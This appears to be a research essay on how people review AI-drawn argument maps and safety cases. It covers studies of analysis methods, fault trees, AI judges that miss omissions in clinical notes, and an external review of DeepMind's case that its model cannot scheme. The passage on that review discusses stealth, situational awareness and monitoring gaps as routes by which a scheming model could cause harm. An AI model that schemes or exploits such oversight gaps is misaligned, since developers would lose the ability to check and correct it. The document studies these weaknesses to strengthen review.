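Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly chose half to be trained in ACH for half a day and told to use it, while the others could use any method. The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 traits were in each tribe, and which of the traits the man had. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the analysts' written work from the same experiment,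 so the two papers report one trial.

| Measure | ACH | Any method |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the probabilities (0 is perfect) | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Total probability given to the four tribes (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Correlation between ratings of each trait's usefulness and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |
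| Final conclusion matched their own working | 64% | 100% |

ACH didn't make the analysts more accurate. Their average error was slightly larger with it, though the difference could be due to chance. Random answers would have had an error of 0.33.

One likely problem is that ACH gives no guidance on how common each possibility is to begin with. Based on his traits alone, treated as independent, the man most likely belonged to the Acanda tribe (36 percent), with the Conda close behind (33 percent). But the Acanda were only 5 percent of the population and the Conda 30 percent. With these shares included, the probability is 46 percent for the Conda and 8 percent for the Acanda, so an analyst could fill in every cell of the grid sensibly and still choose the wrong tribe.

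The grid helped analysts recognise which traits were informative. But in the ACH group, unlike the other group, analysts who were better at this were not noticeably more accurate about the tribes. Reviewers of an argument map could likewise judge each box well but combine their judgments badly.

The trial doesn't establish that ACH is harmful. It was small and used a single artificial problem. Sixteen of the 25 analysts in the comparison group chose to draw a grid, so the trial didn't really compare using a grid with not using one. Only five of the 25 in the ACH group followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 1, the two groups were about equally accurate.

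A larger experiment with vaguer evidence also found no benefit. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, asked 227 Canadian graduates whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, based on background checks and informants of varying reliability. People who used ACH judged no more consistently than people who didn't. Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment in which ACH users tended to score two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as if they were independent, even more so when the overlap was made more obvious. A director who counts a better method and foreign cooperation as independent reasons to publish makes the same mistake.

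These analysts filled in their grids themselves, so building a structure is evidently not enough to improve judgment. The Princeton students had 12 weeks of practice and correction, while the analysts had half a day of training in a method with a questionable scoring rule. A grid also doesn't reliably show how its maker reached a conclusion. Nine of the 25 analysts in the ACH group reached conclusions that didn't match their own grids, so a reviewer who received only the grid would have misunderstood their reasoning.

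### Building a map with an AI system's help

Some newer tools divide the mapping between people and an AI. *MeetMap* (2025) describes one that maps discussions during online meetings. In one version, the AI writes the nodes and people arrange and connect them. In the other, the AI draws the whole map and people edit it.

Six of the 20 users said building the map made them more critical of the AI's output, since they had to read and understand each node before placing it. One said connecting everything took longer because they had "to think, compare, and remember". When the AI drew the whole map, only two users pointed out inaccurate nodes, and the others mostly accepted its links. Still, eight users said the ready-made map simplified the first step and that they then checked and refined it. These are mostly users' own accounts, and they don't show which version led people to catch more of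 the AI's mistakes.

In the experiment by Pang and colleagues, people could edit the AI's tree of reasoning but rarely did unless the AI prompted them. The system that Bhatia and colleagues propose avoids this problem by mapping what people have written themselves, while a separate software agent asks questions about it. In their example, a student writes that collaborative documents are confusing, and the agent asks whether the confusion comes from the collaboration or from the type of document. The map shows that the student's reason has no support, and the student looks for evidence. Bhatia and colleagues have not yet tested whether the system improves reasoning.

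### How much carries over to a reviewer

Most of the benefit of mapping courses probably doesn't carry over to an untrained reviewer who receives an AI system's map. Students who draw a map have to decide which premises work together and what the author has left unstated. Cullen and colleagues report that students' common errors, which instructors corrected, included drawing linked premises as independent reasons and leaving out important assumptions. When an AI system draws the map, it makes these decisions, and the reviewer may not notice that there was anything to decide.

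A reviewer can still benefit from the map's layout, which makes an argument easier to remember and, at least in verbal puzzles, easier to check. Reviewers who have taken a mapping course would probably benefit more, because they know what mistakes to look for, but none of these studies gave AI-drawn maps to people with that training.

A director could also do part of the mapping. The adviser could supply its claims as separate boxes, as in the first version of MeetMap, and show its own map only after the director had connected them. The director would have to decide whether "the institute can fix the flaws in time" supports publication on its own or only together with the other two premises. The director might also notice the missing premise about damage from publication. This would take longer than reading a finished map, so it makes more sense for decisions that are hard to reverse than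 for routine advice. But the adviser would still supply the boxes, and connecting them may not help the director think of an objection that none of them mentions.

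## Considerations that are missing from the map

Reviewers can ask for evidence for any claim they doubt on an argument map, but the map doesn't show them which claims are missing. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, describe the same problem in answer keys written by language models. Reviewers can see and challenge a wrong entry, but to find a missing one they have to work out the answers again.

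The institute's map omits the claim that developers could train their models to pass the published tests. Checking the map more carefully won't reveal this omission, since every premise could come true and the advice could still be bad. A director who spent a week confirming the premises would only become more confident in the advice, and any probability calculated from the boxes would also leave out the danger.

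### Fault trees with missing branches

The classic experiment on omissions used a fault tree, a diagram quite similar to an argument map. A fault tree shows the ways a system can fail, with a branch for each type of cause. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment, which the same researchers had published two years earlier. People saw a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems", but some people saw a version with only three of the named branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

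The researchers ran the experiment with college students, and then with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. The table shows the average estimates.

| Cause | Students, full tree (93) | Students, shortened tree (29) | Mechanics, full tree (13) | Mechanics, shortened tree (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 41.0% | 48.3% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 9.6% | 22.9% |
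| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | 10.8% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | 24.8% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | 2.5% | not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 21.5% |

Removing a branch from the diagram doesn't make cars less likely to fail in that way, so the share for "all other problems" should have grown by the shares of the three missing branches. The students should have given it 46.8 percent, but they gave it only 14.0. Another 26 students, who saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches, gave it 22.7 percent when it should have been 61.1. Their instructions even included a warning that the named categories probably didn't cover everything.

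Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing share into "all other problems" while the two groups of students moved 16 and 28 percent. The samples of mechanics were tiny, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by a shortened tree, though they still didn't adjust fully. An expert on AI testing would probably allow more for what the institute's map leaves out than a newcomer would, but not enough.

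In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a starting failure was less likely overall. An omission may therefore make the overall risk seem lower, as well as shift attention to the causes that remain. For example, if a map of the risks of publishing leaves one out, publishing could look safer.

### Why unnamed possibilities get too little weight

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, offers a general account of these results. According to the theory, people judge the probability of a description, not of the event itself, so two descriptions of the same event can seem unequally likely. Each description has some support, s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. When people compare A with an alternative B, the judged probability of A is

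P(A) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

If A consists of two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then naming them usually adds support:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

*The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, by Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, summarises evidence that a hypothesis generally seems more likely when its components are named and less likely when the components of its alternative are named.

The students' estimates show how large the effect can be. We can treat their estimates for the full tree as levels of support, which gives the battery, fuel and engine branches 53.3 in total and everything else 46.8. With the shortened tree, the students gave "everything else" only 14.0 percent, which implies a support of about 8.7, because 8.7 / (53.3 + 8.7) is 14 percent. So the same set of causes had less than a fifth of its earlier support once most of them were missing from the tree. If nothing else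 changed, the three remaining branches should have grown in proportion, to 42.6, 31.1 and 12.3 percent, and the actual estimates were very close to that.

The original explanation for why unnamed causes lose support was availability, the tendency to judge something as likely if examples come to mind easily. A student who doesn't see "ignition system" on the tree may not think of it. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation against two others, ambiguity and credibility.

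Ambiguity means that a cause may fit more than one branch. Someone who thinks of a dead battery but sees no battery branch might count it as ignition trouble. The students' estimates are consistent with some of this. When the tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, their estimate for ignition more than doubled, from 14.4 to 34.3 percent, but their estimate for mischief rose only from 5.1 to 7.3 percent. If people move causes to a neighbouring branch, they have forgotten less than the totals suggest.

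Credibility means that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes. The experiment's instructions described the three branches on the shortened tree as "major deficiencies", so students could reasonably have inferred that whatever the tree left out was minor.

These explanations call for different remedies. If the director never thinks of the danger of training on the tests, they need a prompt to look beyond the map. If the director thinks of it but treats it as part of "the institute can fix the flaws in time", the map needs clearer boxes. If the director assumes that the adviser considered the danger and dismissed it, the adviser should list the objections it considered, including any it rejected.

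But naming more possibilities can also give remote ones too much weight. Slovic and colleagues mention that researchers working on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, publicised some hypothetical dangers of their work. Public debate soon turned to the most frightening scenarios, and the researchers regretted raising the subject. A map with 20 far-fetched objections might similarly lead the director to reject good advice.

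### Hearing only one side

People who saw the shortened fault trees may not have realised how much was missing. *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) made the omission obvious. In the study, 137 students read short accounts of six legal disputes. In one, a shop manager had a union official arrested for talking to staff on the shop floor, and the official sued for false arrest. Some students read the background and one side's arguments, while others acted as jurors, who read both sides and voted. Everyone predicted how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff.

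The researchers repeatedly told the students who read only one side's arguments that the jurors had seen both sides. The missing arguments contained no new facts and were easy to guess from the background. For example, the shop could obviously reply that the union contract let the manager keep officials off the shop floor. Yet students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, compared with 9.5 among those who read only the defendant's and 11.3 among those who read both.

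The effect was larger when 203 other students watched videos of actors presenting two of the cases, with nearly four minutes for each side. The average was 12.6 votes among students who heard only the plaintiff and 7.7 among those who heard only the defendant.

One-sided readers were also slightly more confident. Each student gave a range that they were 90 percent sure contained the true number of votes. The ranges averaged 10.4 votes wide for students who saw one side and 11.1 for students who saw both, although people with less information should give wider ranges. One-sided readers were no more accurate. Students who saw only the plaintiff's side were off by an average of 4.4 votes, compared with 3.6 for students who saw both sides or only the defendant's. Brenner and colleagues suggest the cause is that people feel more confident when their evidence is consistent, as Kahneman and Tversky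 found with aptitude tests.

The bias was strongest in disputes where both sides had persuasive arguments. The director faces such a dispute, because there are good arguments for and against publishing a testing method, but the adviser's map gives only those in favour.

In another experiment, a single question about the unseen arguments reduced the bias. The 149 students read one side of each of two cases. Before predicting the votes, half of them rated whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than those they had read. Predictions differed by 7.1 votes depending on which side people had read, but by only 2.7 votes among those who were asked the question. On average, people expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker, so they seem to have neglected the other side rather than dismissed it.

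The question may have worked partly by hinting at what the researchers wanted. It also relied on everyone knowing that a defendant has a case, whereas the director may not know that there is a serious case against publishing. Still, asking how strong that case is likely to be takes a few seconds and would at least remind the director that the map is one-sided.

### AI systems that look for omissions

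The director could ask a second AI system to review the map, but language models also have difficulty detecting omissions. Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys by adding a wrong entry or removing a right one. Models detected the additions six to seven times as often as the omissions. Models also report errors in keys that have none. The detection rate for additions was 30 percentage points above this false-alarm rate, but the rate for omissions was only 9 points above it, and that 9-point gap could be due to chance.

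Chen and colleagues worked mainly with the older Qwen2.5 models, which answered without reasoning first, so current systems may do better. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in a more realistic task involving AI scribes, which turn a recorded medical consultation into a note for the patient's file. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven scribes and found that most of the errors in their notes were omissions.

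Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each with a correct note and a copy containing one error. The error was either a missing fact, such as an antibiotic allergy, or an added or altered one. They had AI judges score the notes against the consultation transcript, using eight designs that differed in their instructions, their scoring and how many times they queried the model.

The first measure was how often a judge scored the flawed note below the correct one, where chance is 0.5. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts, but between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions. Real reviewers don't have a correct copy for comparison, so the researchers also tested single notes. The design that did best on pairs flagged 8.3 percent of notes with an omission and 6.5 percent of notes without one, which is hardly better than chance.

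Fox and colleagues tried rewording the instructions, asking the model eight times, and having software search for better prompts. None of these made the judges useful at finding omissions. More time to reason helped somewhat, raising one judge's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67 on a smaller set of notes. The researchers think omissions are harder to catch than invented facts because an invented fact is on the page, while a judge asked "is anything missing?" has no text to examine.

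People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients containing errors the researchers had planted. The doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they caught only about a quarter to a third of either.

This doesn't contradict the fault-tree results, which concern how much weight people give to whatever is missing, not whether they can find it. But it is evidence against assuming that every reviewer will notice false claims more readily than missing ones. Doctors often know what a reply to a patient should include, so they may have a mental checklist that a director who has never published an evaluation method lacks. Fox and colleagues call the comparison with their AI judges only indicative, because the task and the texts were different.

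### Turning an absence into a check

Fox and colleagues partly remedied this by replacing the open question with many closed ones. In their main version, a model first lists the medically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes unsupported or repeated facts and grades the rest by importance. The system then checks whether the note contains each fact, and flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

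This system flagged 24.6 percent of the notes with an omission and 2.7 percent of those without one. A cheaper version used a single prompt that told a model to list the facts and then check them, and gave it time to reason. It flagged 36.9 percent of the notes with an omission and 6.2 percent of those without. Both did better when the missing fact was critical, finding 39.7 and 58.9 percent of those omissions respectively. Both did far better than the ordinary judges, but the cheaper version still missed about two in five critical omissions.

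When the researchers gave an ordinary judge a list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its result on the smaller set rose only from 0.57 to 0.63, whereas judging each fact separately gave 0.79. Reviewers of a map should therefore mark each item on their list as present or absent, rather than just keep the list in mind while forming a general impression.

They should also not average the marks. Correct notes contained 95.3 percent of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9 percent, because one missing fact out of about 38 barely changes the total. At the same rate of false alarms, flagging any note that lacked a critical fact found 20.6 percent of the omissions, while flagging notes whose average fell below a cut-off found 7.6 percent. Similarly, a map that covers 19 of the director's 20 considerations is 95 percent complete, but the missing one may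 be reason enough not to publish.

Looking for every possible gap produces false alarms. When Fox and colleagues also flagged notes that lacked facts of middling importance, they detected 59 percent of omissions but flagged 35.7 percent of the correct notes. Good notes and good maps both leave some things out. Graphionale's prompt, for example, instructs the model to use as few nodes as possible. Reviewers therefore need to decide which items on their list are critical before they compare the list with the map.

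### Lists for an argument map

Checking a map for omissions is harder than checking a clinical note. The AI judges had a transcript containing every fact that a note could omit, but no document lists everything that matters to the institute's decision. Somebody has to write that list, and it may have the same gaps as the map.

Another AI system could write the checklist, but Chen and colleagues found that models are worse at listing things than at judging them. In one experiment, they showed models 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The largest Qwen model scored 0.77 out of 1 when it judged the words one at a time, but 0.48 when it listed all the words that fitted. With time to reason, a newer model, GPT-5.1, almost closed this kind of gap. But no simple rule defines which considerations are relevant to publishing a test, and reasoning did not help GPT-5.1 with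 another task that lacks such a rule, writing tests for computer code. Having a model propose more entries and check them itself didn't solve the problem either. If the adviser writes both the map and the checklist, agreement between them is weak evidence that the map is complete.

The director could instead write a list of considerations before opening the map, because its boxes are likely to shape what comes to mind, much as the branches of the fault tree seem to have done. For a similar reason, the model that lists the facts in Fox and colleagues' main system is not given the note. The director might write down ten considerations in ten minutes, mark three as critical, and then look for each on the map. A colleague who has worked for an AI developer could write a second list, and would be more likely than the director to think of training on the tests.

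Items can also come from the critical questions that argumentation theorists, notably the philosopher Douglas Walton, have worked out for common types of argument. For an argument from expert opinion, one question is whether the expert works in the relevant field. For an argument that someone should do something to reach a goal, the questions concern feasibility, alternatives, side effects and conflicting goals. The table applies these questions to the institute's map and adds one more at the end.

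| Question | Answer on the institute's map |
|---|---|
| Can the institute carry out the plan? | Partly, in "the institute can fix the flaws in time" |
| Would another plan achieve the goal? | None, though the institute could show the method to a few outsiders in confidence |
| Does the plan have harmful side effects? | None |
| Does the plan conflict with another goal? | None, though the institute also needs tests that still work next year |
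| How will other people change their behaviour in response? | None, though developers may train their models on the tests |

The last question comes from Slovic and colleagues' list of dangers that experts have overlooked. For example, dams and levees make floods rarer, but they also make people feel safe enough to build on land that floods. The floods that still happen do so much more damage that average yearly losses rise. Published tests could fail in a similar way, because people respond to them. The list also includes safeguards that look independent but fail together, as when one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. This example might lead the director to notice that a better method and foreign cooperation both depend on outsiders taking an interest.

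A director can ask standard questions without knowing what is missing. But the questions are general, and someone still has to come up with the answers. A director who asks about side effects may think of the staff time required and stop there. The experiments with lists and questions used clinical notes and legal disputes, so we can only guess how much these methods would help reviewers of argument maps.

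The adviser could also draw each critical question as a box on the map, and leave the box empty if the question has no answer. Fox and colleagues describe earlier research in which language models got much better at finding deleted text when a marker showed where each deletion had been. Reviewers normally can't place such markers because they don't know where the gaps are, but a standard set of questions shows where to put them. An adviser might carelessly fill a box with a claim such as "publication has no serious side effects", but the director would then see a claim instead of an omission and could ask for evidence.

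## What safety engineering learned from reviewing mapped arguments

Engineers were reviewing arguments drawn as diagrams long before anyone asked an AI system for advice. In many dangerous industries, a company has to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries have since adopted them, including car making and healthcare.

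The record from safety engineering consists mostly of accident inquiries, expert opinion and close readings of a few cases. It is good evidence of how mapped arguments can fail when lives depend on them, but it can't show whether the same arguments would have misled fewer people if they had been written in prose.

### Goal Structuring Notation

A safety case can be plain prose, but many include a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). GSN is the most used graphical format, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025). The main claim is at the top, and the writers break it into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence. The table shows the main parts, with examples adapted from *MASSC Issue 3*, the UK government's manual on safety cases for military aircraft.

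| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim to support | All aircrew are qualified or are learning from qualified instructors |
| Strategy | The way a goal breaks down into smaller ones | Argue from qualifications and from recent practice |
| Solution | Evidence | Training records and logbooks |
| Context | Definitions and limits | What counts as the minimum qualification |
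| Assumption | Something the writers take as true without arguing for it here | Someone has identified all credible hazards |

Graphionale's maps have no separate place for context or assumptions, though writing these down can improve a claim. For example, the manual notes that "all aircrew are qualified" would be false, because training units have to fly with trainees. The manual uses an example drawn in PowerPoint and stresses that the thinking behind a diagram matters more than the drawing.

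The assumption in the table could hide an omission. The manual places it beneath the claim that flying orders reduce the hazards, because orders can't reduce a hazard nobody has thought of. The manual calls for another part of the safety case to justify the assumption, but a reviewer who sees the box may think someone has already checked. The UK Ministry of Defence warns in its guidance on GSN, *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, that it is harder to identify omissions than to review the content on the page.

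### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and touched a very hot duct, in a part of the fuselage the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case concluded that the aircraft was safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led an inquiry into the loss. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that a careful one would have prevented the accident.

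Haddon-Cave explains in the review's executive summary that the fire hazard was on the list, as H73. But BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", and H73 was both. At the handover meetings, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work. The ministry's team later classed H73 as "Tolerable", and QinetiQ approved BAE's work without having read any of its reports. Most of the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

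In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) says that the Nimrod's crews and engineers had no part in the safety case and that few knew it existed. The ministry signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

The next table shows which failures a better diagram might have prevented. The review did not address this question, so the answers are inferences from its findings.

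| What went wrong | Could a better diagram have helped? |
|---|---|
| BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards open and didn't disclose this | Probably, if it had marked every open hazard and someone had looked |
| The ministry's team classed the fire hazard as tolerable | Perhaps, if it had required a reason for the rating |
| The safety case did not address the lack of fire suppression | Perhaps, if it had included a box for how to put out a fire |
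| QinetiQ approved reports it hadn't read | No |
| Nobody involved the crews and engineers | No |

Haddon-Cave also blamed years of reorganisation and budget cuts, which had distracted the ministry from safety. The people who approved the Nimrod safety case hadn't studied it, so the example is better evidence that a finished document can reassure people who never read it, much as links to sources reassured some people who never clicked on them. It is weak evidence that a tidy diagram misleads people who do study it.

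Haddon-Cave thinks diagrams can mislead. In the speech, he describes GSN charts that are yards long and warns of "a false comfort in complexity". He also cites Tim Kelly, an engineer at the University of York, who wrote that complex, coloured diagrams give both makers and viewers "a warm sense of over-confidence". This is close to illusory rigor. Kelly does not oppose diagrams, since the official *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) includes material from his doctoral thesis. *Safety Case Depictions vs. Safety Cases* (Habli and Kelly, 2007) argues that a safety case depends mainly on its reasoning and evidence, which are different from the picture of them. These warnings come from people who have seen many safety cases, but none of them measured how much confidence the diagrams added.

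Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have the armed forces write them, and rename them "risk cases" so that people would stop assuming safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them.

### Whether arguing for safety creates bias

The engineer Nancy Leveson, whose critiques include *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), thinks that having to show a system is safe leads people to look for evidence that it is. They will find plenty, because most systems work most of the time. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias among her main criticisms. She has also suggested that a regulator who reads the argument may adopt its writers' point of view instead of challenging it. She recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe.

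The UK Ministry of Defence's *Tornado Safety Case* (2004), which covers another British military aircraft, has the kind of starting point she objects to. Its top goal is that the ministry's operations of the aircraft "are acceptably safe". An AI adviser that starts from "the institute should publish" and looks for supporting claims does much the same thing.

Defenders of safety cases have several replies. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, reject some criticisms for wrongly assuming that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. On an engineers' mailing list, Ladkin (2014) asked why, if this bias is such a serious problem, the people who certify civil aircraft don't suffer badly from it too. In another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor wrote that companies present the same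 evidence for the same equipment under both systems, and reported seeing no systematic bias among the assessors.

Those replies rely on experts noticing bias in their colleagues' work, which is hard. A better reply, from the thread *Measurement + Control*, is that any demonstration of safety invites confirmation bias, and that writing down the reasons helps people resist it. Its writer concedes that many companies write the argument after building the system, which supports Leveson.

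So the dispute is partly about what to compare safety cases with. Confirmation bias may well affect them, but it may affect checklists and ordinary test reports just as much. Nobody has settled this. *Safety Cases*, by Habli and others, says in its abstract that "almost no research" has tested supporters' claims for the method.

### Fallacies in real safety cases

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for bad reasoning in three published safety cases. One was for flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe, one was a preliminary case for European airspace as a whole, and one was for storing radioactive waste in a layer of clay in Switzerland. Two reviewers separately read each argument and marked what they thought was faulty reasoning, then agreed on a final list.

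| Safety case | What they reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Combined list | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Whole airspace | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| Radioactive waste | 22 pages of bulleted prose | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

One mistake was to give evidence that didn't support the claim above it. The separation case claimed there was enough evidence that the training for flight crews was well designed. Arrows connected this claim to four boxes beneath it, but only one was about how good the design was. The other three stated that someone had specified various parts of the training, which is no evidence that the design was good.

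The whole-airspace case contained a subtler mistake. Its argument was that the airspace was safe because each region was safe, but it left out handovers of aircraft between controllers in neighbouring regions. The conclusion could therefore have been false even if every box in the map was true. Greenwell and colleagues count this as a form of omission, one of eight categories into which they sort 33 fallacies.

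A single careful reviewer is not enough. For the two GSN arguments, each reviewer working alone would have missed between 29 and 48 percent of the items on their combined list. Part of the gap arose because reviewer A stopped marking one repeated mistake after the first few instances, but the two also marked different passages of the separation case as ambiguous.

The reviewers found far fewer fallacies in the prose argument, and both found it the most convincing. This doesn't show that prose is better, because the prose argument may have been better reasoned, or diagrams may have helped the reviewers catch more of the fallacies in the GSN arguments. To find out, someone would need to give reviewers the same argument in both forms.

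Experiments of that kind on safety arguments are hard to find. The nearest comparison concerns descriptions of security risks. *Model comprehension for security risk assessment* found that people answered simple questions about the risks, and sometimes complex ones, better from tables than from diagrams. But these experiments tested comprehension, not whether people could spot a bad argument.

### Assurance 2.0

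In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out a stricter kind of safety case. Its main requirements are that writers justify each step of the argument, search systematically for defeaters, and record how they answered them. Bloomfield and Rushby call the aim indefeasible confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

Writers build the argument from five standard kinds of step, each with conditions. Each step has to be valid as far as possible. This often requires an extra claim that supports the step itself, which *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes as a side claim. In the whole-airspace case, the step from "each region is safe" to "the airspace is safe" would need the side claim that handovers between regions are safe too.

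On the institute's map, the side claim would be the missing premise about damage from publication. "Developers will train their models on the tests" is a defeater for that claim. The adviser could answer the doubt with evidence, perhaps by showing that the institute can write new questions fast enough. The adviser could also change the plan, for instance by keeping some questions secret, or leave the doubt unresolved and ask the director to accept it as a known risk. Bloomfield and Rushby call a doubt accepted in this way a residual doubt.

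*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies these rules to a published example about AI and hacking. One claim in the example is that monitoring will detect every new kind of cyberattack within a day. The evidence for this claim has a defeater, and the example includes no explanation of whether the doubt would be removed or accepted. Under Assurance 2.0, a safety case fails if it has a serious doubt that nobody can remove or reduce. But Bloomfield and Rushby let users of the method decide how much doubt is too much.

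They also recommend countercases, which are arguments that the system is not safe enough. A countercase answers part of Leveson's objection, because it gives someone the job of arguing the other side. Even with these measures, everyone may miss the most important doubt. A completed case records only the defeaters people found, so a reviewer still has to judge how hard they looked.

### Reviewing a safety case for an AI model

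AI developers have begun to write safety cases for their most capable models. Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, think many of these leave out much of the safety-case method. One attaches evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. They also object to cases that rely mainly on tests of a finished model. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not just because it passed its tests.

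The most detailed account of reviewing such a case comes from Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Google DeepMind had argued in 2025 that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
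2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that stealth or lacks enough of that awareness.

If both abilities are necessary, lacking either one makes the model safe in this respect. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, about four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0 and tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy.

One claim supporting the first premise was that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled the evidence for it "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short analogy with human employees. A label on a diagram can make a claim look better supported than it is. But because DeepMind had stated the claim separately, the reviewers knew exactly what to test.

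The reviewers found two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software mistake at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both were accidents and involved no stealth, but if a careless change can get past ordinary controls, a deliberate one that looks careless probably can too. The examples don't refute the whole argument, since a model might still need to understand its situation to do this on purpose. The reviewers thought DeepMind's tests only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked that understanding in real use.

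Other problems were in the wording. DeepMind's main claim was that "model X in deployment Y" could not cause severe harm, but the paper did not define severe harm. It also did not specify whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. A reviewer who checked only whether the boxes fitted together could miss both problems.

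It is hard to know how much Assurance 2.0 contributed. At the start, each reviewer read the paper alone and wrote down their doubts. Together, these lists already contained many of the concerns the reviewers later developed, and the more experienced reviewers had noticed more of them. All six had studied the method the week before, so even the first reading wasn't free of its influence. There was no comparison group, and Bloomfield was reviewing with a method he had helped to create.

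When the reviewers went back to their first lists, they also found a few significant doubts that they had never followed up in the structured work. One was that the safety case considered whether the model could scheme but not whether it was inclined to. A structured review can evidently have omissions of its own, and keeping the first notes is an easy way to find them.

Barrett and colleagues advise each reviewer to work out individually how a system could cause harm before reading the developer's analysis or discussing the question with other reviewers. They also commend DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly. They judged that argument by the standard for a decision to deploy a model, though they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for such a decision or had meant it only as research.

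### Safety cases that AI systems write or review

Four person-months is a long time for a company that wants to release a model, so it is tempting to give the work to AI. *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023) explores having GPT-4, now an old model, write safety cases in structured prose that software can turn into GSN diagrams. *LLMs as Judges* explores having language models review such diagrams. Models could probably save time on some of the checks that Greenwell and colleagues did by hand, such as checking whether each piece of evidence bears on the claim above it.

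The search for defeaters is riskier to hand over, given how badly AI judges did at finding omissions in medical notes. Suppose the institute's adviser lists 30 doubts about publishing and answers every one. The director may take the long list as proof of a thorough search, even if the adviser never thought of developers training on the tests and so the map omits that doubt.

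## How to calculate which link is weakest

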